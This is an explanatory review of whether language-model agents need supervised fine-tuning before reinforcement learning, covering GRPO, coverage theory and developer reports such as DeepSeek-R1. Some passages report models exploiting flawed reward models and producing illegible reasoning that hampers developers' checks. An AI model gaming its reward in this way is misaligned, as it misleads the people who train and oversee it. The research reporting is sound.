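# Do LLM Agents Need Supervised Fine-Tuning Before Reinforcement Learning?

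## What a cold start is and what it would mean to need one

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the result, and continues until it has finished a task. Developers often train such agents in two steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate recorded examples of good tool use. In the second, reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The SFT phase that prepares a model for RL is called a "cold start".

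Whether agents need that preparation became an open question in January 2025, when *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had learned to reason through RL without prior SFT. Other groups have since trained agents the same way, by direct RL, which many papers call "zero RL". Papers use "cold start" in two opposite senses. *ASTER* (2026), a study of models that reason with tools, uses "Zero" for RL without a cold start, whereas *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes R1-Zero as "adopting a cold-start approach", meaning that its RL began without SFT. *ASTER*'s usage is now the common one.

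### The loop and its record

An agent with a search tool might be asked how old the architect of the Sydney Opera House was when the building opened. It might reason that it needs a name and a date, and search for the building's architect and opening day. The tool returns a passage that mentions Jørn Utzon and 20 October 1973. The agent then searches for Utzon's date of birth and gets 9 April 1918. It subtracts and answers 55. A trajectory is the whole record of the question, the reasoning, the two tool calls, their results and the answer.

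In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) write the probability of a trajectory as the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given everything before it, including tool results. This product shrinks quickly as steps are added, so a model can be fairly good at every part of a long task and still rarely finish it. A model that makes the right choice 90% of the time gets through four choices in a row about 66% of the time, and through twenty about 12% of the time. A single tool call with a missing bracket may be enough to spoil an attempt.

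### Learning from examples

In SFT the model reads an example trajectory and, at each token (a word or piece of a word), assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

SFT loss = − Σ log p(next token | everything before it)

Training adjusts the model to reduce this sum. A token to which the model assigned probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one assigned probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore mainly pushes the model toward steps that it would not have taken by itself.

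*MLToolBench* (2026), which trains agents to develop machine-learning software, gives a typical recipe. A language model first writes guidance for each task on which diagnostic tools to call. A stronger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, then works in the environment with this guidance in its prompt. *MLToolBench* filters the resulting trajectories and removes the guidance, so the student's training data contains only the task and the interaction. The loss applies only to the tokens that the agent wrote. Tool outputs remain in the context but are excluded from the loss because the student doesn't need to learn to generate them.

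*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained only to imitate experts can drift into situations the examples never covered, and its errors then compound.

### Learning from attempts

RL maximises the average reward of the model's own outputs instead of training on examples. Jiang and colleagues compare the gradients of the two methods, which are similar in that both raise the log-probability of some text. In SFT that text comes from the examples, while in RL the model writes it and the reward scales the increase. This difference matters to the dispute because RL can reward only attempts the model actually makes, while SFT can raise the probability of a trajectory the model would almost never produce on its own.

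Much of the work on agents uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each task the model makes a group of attempts, and each attempt i receives a reward r. GRPO then computes an "advantage" for the attempt by comparing it with its own group:

advantage of attempt i = (r of attempt i − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the basic version, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. To keep training stable, a clipping rule limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the objective in one update, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference copy of the model.

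Suppose the agent tries the opera house question eight times and gets the right answer, 55, once. With a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. Had four attempts succeeded, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that, in general, a success gets an advantage equal to the square root of failures over successes, so rarer successes get larger advantages. Some researchers have proposed leaving out the division by the standard deviation, since it favours questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that questions the model rarely answers correctly would then count for less, and that these may be valuable. They may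 be most of the questions that a model without a cold start can learn from.

### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and so is every advantage. The group takes as much computing time as any other but doesn't change the model. The same happens when all eight succeed. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that loss and accuracy look stable on the usual training charts even when the updates have stopped having any effect.

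If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of G attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. The table gives this probability for groups of 8, 16 and 64. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 | Average attempts to the first success |
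|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94% | 99.7% | nearly 100% | about 3 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 47% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% | 1,000 |
| 0 | none | none | none | never |

Much of the case for a cold start rests on this table. If a short phase of imitation raises p from 0.001 to 0.3, the share of useful groups rises from under one in a hundred to almost all of them. Larger groups help when p is 0.01, though the largest takes eight times as much compute. When p is 0, neither larger groups nor a better choice of tasks helps. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026), which studies how to pick tasks that will give a signal, states that no sampler can create a gradient in that case.

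In real training sets, p varies from task to task. Koyluoglu had the small model Qwen3-1.7B answer 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each before training, and it got either none or all of the answers right on 51.4% of them. The model could still learn from the rest, and what it learns on easier tasks may raise p on harder ones. A high share of groups that give no signal also does not prove that a model is too weak. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that only about 20% of prompts gave a signal when they trained models to call tools, but much of the waste came from prompts that the models already solved every time, which a cold start would not have fixed.

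Choosing tasks that suit the model can provide some of the same benefit as a cold start. Yu and colleagues trained two models on the same problems after a cold start, and the weaker one, Qwen2.5-7B, stalled. They then measured its success rate over eight attempts at each problem, dropped the problems at 0% and 100%, and adjusted the mix of difficulty. The model improved on the new set. So a cold start does not guarantee a useful p, and a developer without a useful p can look for easier tasks.

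*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model's initial success rate affects RL on a very simple task. The model earned a reward only if its output contained the exact words of one particular film quotation. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before RL, and it still never did afterward. RL raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate from 0.48% to 10%. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5%, made no visible progress for about 40 steps, and then climbed to 99.9%. When Qwen3-8B was first fine-tuned on data in which the quotation made up a fifth of the examples, it started at 42.8%, and RL took it to 100%. Reciting a quotation is very different from using tools, but the experiment isolates what a cold start can do when the starting model produces no rewarded samples for RL to learn from.

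### Rewards and entropy

Everything so far assumes a sparse reward, which depends only on the final outcome and is usually 0 or 1. With this reward, an agent that finds both of Utzon's dates but subtracts them wrongly scores the same as one that never searches. A dense reward also gives credit for partial progress, such as a valid tool call or a useful fact. The eight failed attempts then get different scores, and GRPO can use the differences to train the agent.

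A dense reward can have a large effect. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a competition mathematics problem that it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. RL with a sparse reward raised the success rate to 10%, and RL with a dense reward raised it to 92%. (The sparse result also suggests that p alone is not a reliable guide to how well RL will work, since a similar starting point was enough for near-perfect success on the film quotation.) However, the dense reward depended on already knowing the solution, because the researchers had to list five milestones on the way to it for another model to check. A reward of this kind therefore contains some of the information that a demonstration would provide.

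Other dense rewards need less prior knowledge but depend on success in a different way. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) trains a search agent that stores facts as it works, and rewards it for facts that appear more often in a group's successful attempts. If every attempt in a group fails, there is no success to credit facts for, and only fixed penalties for faults such as malformed output and repeated searches remain. A dense reward therefore does not always let a model start from zero success.

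Entropy measures how spread out a model's choices are. For the next token it is −Σ p log p, summed over all possible tokens. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens each have half. Yu and colleagues treat it as a gauge of how widely a model explores. In the table's terms, a model with zero entropy gives the same answer all eight times, so its p on every task is either 0 or 1 and no group contains both successes and failures. A cold start may thus raise the chance of success while narrowing the range of things the model tries.

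### What "without SFT" leaves in

The starting model, to which a developer applies the cold start or direct RL, can be a base, instruct or reasoning model. A base model has had only pretraining, which teaches it to predict text. An instruct model has been further trained by its developer to follow instructions, often on examples that include tool calls. A reasoning model has also learned to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

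When a paper describes an agent trained "without SFT", the starting model is often an instruct model. It has already been trained on many examples of answering questions and following a format, and perhaps of calling tools, but it has not had SFT for the task at hand. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base scores 58.6 on IFEval, a test of following precise written instructions, while DeepSeek-V3, the same model after SFT and RL, scores 86.1. An agent that must write its tool calls in a fixed format has a considerable advantage if it starts from DeepSeek-V3.

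A model labelled "Base" may already have been fine-tuned. Clay and colleagues use the label for any model they have not altered themselves, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in their mathematics experiment. That model's starting score of 3.9% already includes the benefit of its developer's fine-tuning.

Even a true base model may have seen the relevant behaviour in pretraining. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its pretraining data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, as well as a good deal of mathematical and code-related text. To check whether this explained its results, it also ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning model and so could not have learned from one. RL still raised the model's competition mathematics results well above those of its instruct version. For agents, the line between pretraining and a cold start has become harder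 to draw. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes putting tool-use trajectories, including some from the developers' own RL runs, directly into pretraining, which gives the base model something very like a cold start. When base models pretrained with and without this data were then given the same explicit cold start, the one with the data trained more stably under RL and reached a higher level.

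"No SFT" is best read as "no SFT for this task", and a result from an instruct model cannot show that RL would work starting from a base model.

### Four meanings of "necessary"

The claim that agents need a cold start can mean any of four things. DeepSeek's first report on R1 already distinguished some of them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the report's reasoning, DeepSeek asked whether a small amount of cold-start data could improve reasoning further or speed up convergence, and how to train a user-friendly model. It did not need to ask whether RL could learn at all without such data, because R1-Zero had just shown that it could.

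The learning claim is that a model learns nothing from RL without a cold start. One direct RL run whose success rate climbs well above its starting point refutes the claim for that model, task and reward. A flat run supports it only within the same limits. For agents, the claim is often that RL will not teach tool use. *ImagineAgent* (2026), which presents a system that interprets images with the help of tools, tried direct RL first and added SFT after the model called its tools less and less. But a decline in tool calls shows a failure to learn only if the success rate is also flat, since a model can drop a tool and still score higher.

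According to the ceiling claim, direct RL works but levels off at a lower performance than RL after a cold start. Testing this requires running RL with and without the cold start on the same tasks until both runs level off, since a gap at a fixed step may only show that one run had a head start. *AdaReasoner* (2026), which studies visual reasoning with tools, provides the right type of evidence. Compared with RL alone, a cold start before RL added 24.93 points on one task and 19.82 on another. *AdaReasoner* nevertheless suggests that RL alone may be better for more open-ended tasks. The quality of the demonstrations also matters. In *ASTER*, cold starts on examples with few and shallow tool calls failed to beat direct RL.

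The cost claim is that both routes reach the same performance but direct RL takes longer. The film quotation is a clear example. Qwen2-7B reached 99.9% without a cold start and 99.6% with one, but without one it stayed on a plateau for about the first 40 steps. A researcher who stopped at step 30 would have reported that RL learned nothing, so a short run cannot distinguish the cost claim from the learning claim. A fair comparison also has to count the work that goes into the cold start, including generating the stronger model's attempts, filtering them and fine-tuning on them.

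The last claim, about usability, is that direct RL produces a capable model whose output people cannot read or use. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, and DeepSeek calls its motive for adding a cold start "primarily product-driven". Benchmark scores cannot test this claim, because a grader that checks only the final answer does not score the language of the reasoning. Agents' tool calls are partly protected, since a tool rejects a malformed call and the attempt then tends to fail, so RL discourages such calls. The reasoning between calls has no comparable check. SFT is not the only way to make that reasoning readable, since DeepSeek also added a reward during RL for keeping to one language, although this slightly reduced performance.

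## What developers of large models report doing, from DeepSeek-R1-Zero to 2026

### Imitation first

Before 2025, developers who applied RL to a language model usually fine-tuned it on examples first. The standard recipe came from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on good answers that people had written to a set of prompts. People then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used RL to train the fine-tuned model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original fine-tuned model.

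The supervised stage also made RL less likely to exploit flaws in the reward. A reward model only approximates human judgement, so RL can find text that scores well without being good. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) trained language models on tasks such as summarising news and continuing film reviews, using automatic measures of quality as rewards. They compared RL with and without supervised training on the task beforehand, and the models without it exploited the reward. In the film review task, a classifier rewarded positive continuations. When the researchers removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, RL earned high rewards with less natural text. Combining supervised training with RL worked best, and a model with 220 million parameters trained both ways outperformed a model with 3 billion that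 had only supervised training.

This is a good argument for a cold start when the reward is easy to exploit. It is weaker when a program can check a math answer against the correct one, which is the kind of reward DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek applied RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, because it suspected that imitation might do harm. *DeepSeek-R1*, published in *Nature* in September 2025, argues that solutions written by people often omit the steps in which a solver reflects and checks, so a model that imitates them may never learn to take those steps.

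DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and following this format. A program compared mathematics answers with a reference and ran the model's code against test cases for programming problems. DeepSeek used no reward model for these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit reward models during long RL runs. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and training lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

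On AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

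The starting score of 15.6% matters as much as the final one. If a model solved every problem at that rate, 93% of its groups of 16 attempts would include at least one success. Success rates vary across real problems, but DeepSeek-V3-Base clearly did not always fail. DeepSeek credits the result partly to the base model's pretraining.

R1-Zero refutes the learning claim for a large base model on problems with checkable answers, but it isn't direct evidence about agents because it wrote one long text per problem and called no tools. DeepSeek also listed the inability to use search engines or calculators among R1's limitations. The evidence that direct RL can teach tool use comes mostly from smaller models.

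### Why R1 had a cold start

R1-Zero mixed languages, wrote reasoning that was hard to read, and did poorly outside the areas its rewards covered. On IFEval it scored 46.6, below the base model's 58.6.

For R1, DeepSeek prepared a cold start of a few thousand examples, and most of the reasoning in them came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero answers to each prompt and kept those that were correct and reasonably readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it using theirs as examples, and people checked the results. Where the reasoning mixed languages, DeepSeek-V3 translated it into the language of the question. The cold start therefore gave R1 a skill that R1-Zero had already learned through RL, in a more presentable form.

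DeepSeek then alternated the two methods. It fine-tuned the base model on the cold-start examples and ran RL on the result. It next carried out a second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems, and finished with another round of RL. DeepSeek published scores for every stage:

| Test | R1-Zero (RL only) | Cold start only | Cold start, then RL | After second SFT | Final R1 |
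|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (competition mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
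| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Comparing R1-Zero with the model that had a cold start before RL nearly isolates the effect of a cold start in a very large model. R1-Zero did better on competition mathematics and science, and worse on programming and following instructions. Even the final R1 scored below R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA. On IFEval, the cold-start model was 25 points ahead of R1-Zero before its own RL, which added only 0.3 points. These results support the claim that a cold start makes a model more usable, but not the claim that direct RL has a lower ceiling in mathematics.

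However, two other differences in training could each account for part of R1-Zero's lead in mathematics. R1-Zero could write answers of up to 65,536 tokens for the last 2,200 steps of its training, while the limit in R1's first round of RL was 32,768. That round also included the reward for keeping to one language, which lowered performance somewhat.

DeepSeek concluded that RL is indispensable for finding ways of reasoning that human examples don't contain, and SFT for tasks that have no reliable reward, such as creative writing and open-ended questions. In the final round of RL, DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them when trained on them for longer. Ramamurthy and colleagues had encountered the same problem three years earlier.

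### Smaller and larger models

DeepSeek first tried direct RL on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. Direct RL worked only when DeepSeek moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek advised other researchers to use large models when testing RL from scratch.

Size is only part of the explanation. DeepSeek also tried direct RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, an older mathematics model no larger than the smaller model that failed. After this training, it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its instruct version. Its specialised pretraining probably gave it more correct attempts to learn from.

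Examples may also be more useful to a smaller model as a replacement for RL than as preparation for it. DeepSeek ran RL on the base model Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. A Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 72.6% after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on the 800,000 examples without RL. These results compare SFT with RL and do not test SFT as preparation for RL, though they are sometimes taken as evidence for a cold start. The higher score also depended on having a stronger model to imitate, which DeepSeek had trained with RL.

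In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied direct RL to a trillion-parameter base model, using mathematics problems. After the first stage of RL, the model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026, compared with 65.3% for a 104-billion-parameter model from the same family after the same stage. This is consistent with DeepSeek's advice about model size.

The work also shows why direct RL can be hard to run. A base model rarely writes out its reasoning step by step, so RL has to raise the probability of tokens that the model seldom produces. Tang and colleagues compared several algorithms on the smaller model. Those that made the largest updates to rare tokens were much faster than GRPO at reducing the share of groups in which every attempt failed, but they were also the most likely to become unstable. In one run without a penalty for drifting from a reference model, entropy collapsed and the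 reward eventually crashed. The training method caused this failure, but a developer who saw only that run might have concluded that the model needed a cold start.

After the first stage of RL, the researchers collected the model's shortest correct answers, cut the parts that the model itself judged redundant, and fine-tuned the original base model on the rest. They then resumed RL. The score on AIME 2026 rose to 88.1% after the fine-tuning and 92.5% after the second stage of RL. This resembles what DeepSeek did with R1-Zero's answers. "Zero" here means that no human or outside model supplied the reasoning, but the second stage of RL still started from a supervised fine-tuned model.

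### Does direct RL make reasoning harder to read?

The complaint that R1-Zero's reasoning is hard to read matters because developers use a model's reasoning to check what it is doing, and an agent may take many actions between visible answers. If direct RL makes reasoning unreadable, that would be a reason to keep the cold start even if it doesn't improve performance.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives reason to doubt that a cold start permanently fixes unreadable reasoning. DeepSeek took the reasoning examples for its second round of SFT from a model that had already been through a cold start and RL with the language reward. That model's output was still "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", so DeepSeek filtered out reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Some of the unreadability had either survived the cold start or come back during RL.

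*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and the Qwen reasoning model QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words in their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Anthropic's Claude models were easier to read. R1 had this problem despite a cold start designed to make its reasoning readable, which R1-Zero lacked. The finding about R1 is in some doubt, however. *r1 cot illegibility revisited* reports difficulty reproducing it with the same code and a different company serving the model, and another researcher had similar trouble. Some of the nonsense may therefore have come from the way a provider ran R1.

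Tang and colleagues also found that scaling up direct RL produced poorly readable reasoning, but they report that their finished model did well. A language model judge rated its reasoning on 90 AIME problems above that of each of four other models, including GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. On problems that all five models solved, it used less than half as many tokens as the others. However, the training included a step that shortened the reasoning and removed redundant parts, so the result does not show how readable the output of RL alone was. A language model may also rate a text as easy to follow when a person would not.

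None of these measurements isolates the effect of SFT. That would take two RL runs with the same base model and rewards, one with a cold start and one without, and people to read the results. The evidence suggests that direct RL often produces reasoning that is hard to read, and that a cold start does not reliably fix this.

### The move toward RL and two objections

After R1, RL made up a growing part of post-training. In late 2025, *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) described scaling up RL with checkable rewards as the "dominant paradigm" for improving models at this stage. Two papers from 2025 gave reasons to think that RL alone was not enough.

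*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions of the same models after RL. The main measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts, often hundreds. The researchers concluded that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, and may narrow the range of problems it can solve. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, could extend that range. If this is right, a model that cannot do a task at all needs examples from another source.

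For many purposes, though, developers want reliability. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME would be a large practical gain even if the base model could have solved the same problems with enough attempts. Tang and colleagues also argue that the dispute presents a false choice. They describe an early phase of "discovery" in their trillion-parameter run, when the range of problems the model could solve expanded, followed by a long phase of "sharpening" within that range. Their evidence comes only from mathematics and one family of models, and they describe the first phase as unlocking "dormant" abilities, so it is unclear how much of the added ability was new.

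Some developers have built their training around this view of RL. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, from the Russian company Yandex, argues that RL may mainly raise the probability of successful trajectories that a base model can already produce, so the model should see examples of reasoning before post-training. Yandex added a late stage of pretraining on reasoning and agentic data. The share of AIME 2026 problems that the base model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 33.3% to 96.7%. RL on such a model has successful attempts to reinforce on almost every problem, but the model has already learned from many demonstrations before RL begins.

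The other objection concerns format. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained models on a navigation task and a card game where the player combines four cards to reach a target number. When they changed the rules, models trained by RL adapted better than those trained by SFT. But applying RL directly to Llama-3.2-Vision-11B failed, because the model wrote long, unstructured answers from which the scoring program could not extract a usable result. The model needed SFT to fix the format before RL could teach it anything else.

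This would matter a lot for agents, but it applies mainly to models that follow instructions poorly. An instruct model that already writes valid tool calls has much less of this problem. DeepSeek taught R1-Zero its format with a template and a reward, without any examples.

### Where tool-use examples enter

Developers of large agents have generally kept the supervised stage. They differ in whether the model first sees examples of tool use in pretraining, in mid-training (continued pretraining on selected data), or in SFT.

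INTELLECT-3, from the American company Prime Intellect, is among the best documented of these agents. Senghaas and colleagues started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and ran SFT in two phases. The first used about 217 billion tokens, mostly reasoning about mathematics, code and science. It included 800,000 tool-use examples, but these were short and made up less than 2% of the tokens. The second, smaller phase concentrated on agents. It added some 165,000 examples of fixing software, calling tools and working in the developers' own training environments, and raised the maximum text length from about 65,000 to 98,000 tokens. The developers then used RL to train the model on tasks that included web research and repairing real software projects.

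Senghaas and colleagues say that SFT gave INTELLECT-3 "a strong prior and a stable behavioral foundation" for RL, but they don't test RL without SFT. To check their web-research environment, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 884 examples and then ran RL, during which its reward rose. This shows that the combination works in a small model, but not what the 884 examples contributed. The published results for INTELLECT-3 cover mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, but not tool use, so they can't show how much the agentic phase helped either. INTELLECT-3 outperformed Zhipu's own post-trained version of the same base model on all six tests. Its rewards were still rising when RL stopped.

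DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1, generated much of the reasoning in the first phase and the examples from the developers' own environments in the second. INTELLECT-3 therefore learned through SFT some of what another company's model had learned through RL. A developer that skips SFT now gives up an inexpensive source of skills that did not exist when DeepSeek trained R1-Zero.

Yandex moved tool use even earlier, into pretraining. Its first attempt included reasoning examples in pretraining but no tool use, and after a cold start this model did substantially worse on most agent tests than a Qwen base model given the same cold start. Adding tool-use trajectories to pretraining closed much of the gap. The added data included 7 billion tokens of work in simulated environments, where an agent finds, creates and updates records, and about a billion tokens of multi-step web searches. The search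 data raised the score on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, by about 3 points.

Yandex also compared the model before and after the whole late stage of pretraining, again with the same cold start for both. The later version did better on every agent test. Its score rose from 31.0% to 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix faults in real software, but only from 67.8% to 69.2% on a test of function calling. The gains may differ because a cold start can teach the form of a tool call fairly quickly, while the ability to carry out a long repair depends more on what the model learned before. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the reasoning examples from that of the tool-use examples, and it does not show whether the later version needed the cold start.

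Reports from other Chinese developers describe similar sequences. In *GLM-4.5* (2025), Zhipu included synthetic agent trajectories in mid-training, gave the model a cold start, and then ran RL. For agent tasks, it repeated the cold start with better examples generated by the RL-trained model, then ran RL again. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes SFT followed by RL, with the tool-use examples for SFT generated by a large system of thousands of real tools and many more simulated ones. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes a web research model trained with agentic mid-training, an SFT cold start and RL. In *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), also from Alibaba, post-training begins with a cold start on long reasoning and includes tool use in a later RL stage.

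DeepSeek was still using SFT before RL in September 2026, although its R1-Zero had done the most to raise doubts about this cold start. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model for long agent tasks that was trained with SFT, then RL, then on-policy distillation, in which a model produces its own attempts and learns from a teacher's assessment of them. DeepSeek calls this the "standard paradigm" and says that it made no changes to the algorithms. It focused on generating tasks and environments automatically, and on increasing the number of tasks and attempts during RL.

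### What these reports can establish

The developers' reports are strong evidence that a cold start followed by RL works at scale, but much weaker evidence that the cold start is necessary, because almost none of them includes a comparison with the same agent trained without one. Yandex varied the pretraining but kept the cold start fixed, and Prime Intellect used SFT throughout. DeepSeek published something close to this comparison for R1, but that model did not use tools.

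The widespread use of SFT is weaker evidence that agents need it before RL than it might seem. A company usually needs one model that can chat, write and follow instructions as well as act as an agent, and RL has no reliable reward for some of those tasks. Developers would therefore include SFT even if it did nothing for tool use. A large RL run can also occupy hundreds of processors for weeks (INTELLECT-3's used 480), so a developer who already has suitable examples has little reason to risk a run to find out whether they were needed. Developers could make these choices whether a cold start is essential, only saves time, or only makes the output easier to use.

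Published recipes are also a selected sample. *DeepSeek-R1* is unusual in describing failures with smaller models, without which R1-Zero would have made direct RL look easier than it was. Other developers may have tried direct RL on a large agent and given up, or found that the cold start made no difference, without publishing either result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest models, publish extensive test results but say little about the order of their training stages or the examples they use. The public record therefore comes mainly from companies that release their models' weights, and it doesn't show whether the most capable agents of 2026 were trained by imitation before RL.

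## Theory: how much the starting model must already be able to do

Theoretical papers on RL for language models address how likely a model must already be to succeed at a task before RL can improve the model with a reasonable amount of training. They rarely discuss cold starts, which are a specific case of this problem. Coverage is the usual term for the probability that the starting model gives to successful trajectories. If a model has less coverage than RL needs, the developer has to increase it some other way, and training on example trajectories is an obvious option.

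### A formula for coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, measure coverage with a single number:

coverage coefficient = average over tasks of 1 / (probability that the starting model gives the right response)

For one task, this is the average number of attempts up to the first success, so a high coefficient means poor coverage.

Hard tasks count heavily in this average. Suppose a model solves half of its training tasks 50% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time. Its overall success rate is about 25%, but its coefficient is 501, almost entirely because of the hard half. One task that the model can never solve makes the coefficient infinite.

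Huang and colleagues studied models that improve by evaluating their own responses, without an outside reward, so they define the "right" response as the one to which the starting model assigns the highest probability. They proved that, in the worst case, the number of responses a learner has to sample grows at least in proportion to the coefficient. The same formula is useful for agents if "right" means whatever earns the reward, but the proof does not automatically apply to that case.

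### Coverage over many tool calls

If an agent must make ten tool calls and gets each one right with probability 0.9, it gets all ten right 35% of the time. If the probability is 0.5 per call, it gets all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

| Chance that each call is right | Ten calls all right | Average attempts needed | Twenty calls all right | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
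| 0.9 | 35% | about 3 | 12% | about 8 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | about 35 | 0.08% | about 1,250 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 million |

Small improvements per call therefore have very large effects. Raising the chance of getting one call right from 0.5 to 0.9 makes ten right calls in a row 357 times as likely. A cold start that teaches little more than the correct form of a call could turn a task on which the model almost never succeeds during RL into one on which it often does.

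The table understates real agents' chances of success because it assumes that one wrong call ruins the attempt. An agent can often read an error message and try again, and several different searches may turn up the same fact. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguish coverage of a whole response from coverage of its final answer. Answer-level coverage counts every route to the right answer, so it is never worse and can be much better. It is also more relevant for an agent whose reward depends only on the answer.

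### The cost of finding a rare success

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) separates the number of responses the model has to generate during RL from the number that have to be scored. The number scored can matter more when a person or a slow program does the scoring.

Their version of the coverage coefficient compares the starting model with the best model RL could reach. It is the largest ratio between the probabilities the two models give to the same response. RL usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which limits this ratio. If rewards span a range R and the penalty has strength β, the ratio is at most exp(R/β), or about 22,000 for R = 1 and β = 0.1.

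Foster and colleagues proved that, on some problems, every algorithm must either score a fixed fraction of all possible responses, which is infeasible for long texts, or generate a number of responses that grows with the coverage coefficient, up to a limit that depends on the penalty. The proof uses a problem with one prompt and one hidden response that earns a high reward. A learner can try different parameter settings until one happens to make the hidden response likely, but this takes exponentially long when there are many parameters. Otherwise, it has to keep sampling from the starting model until the response appears.

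The result makes coverage necessary for limiting the number of responses generated, but not the number scored. The researchers' algorithm, SpannerSampling, generates many responses and sends one for scoring only if it differs enough from those already scored. It then fits a model of the reward to the scores and uses this model to guide its search. The number of responses it must generate depends on coverage, but the number of scores it needs does not.

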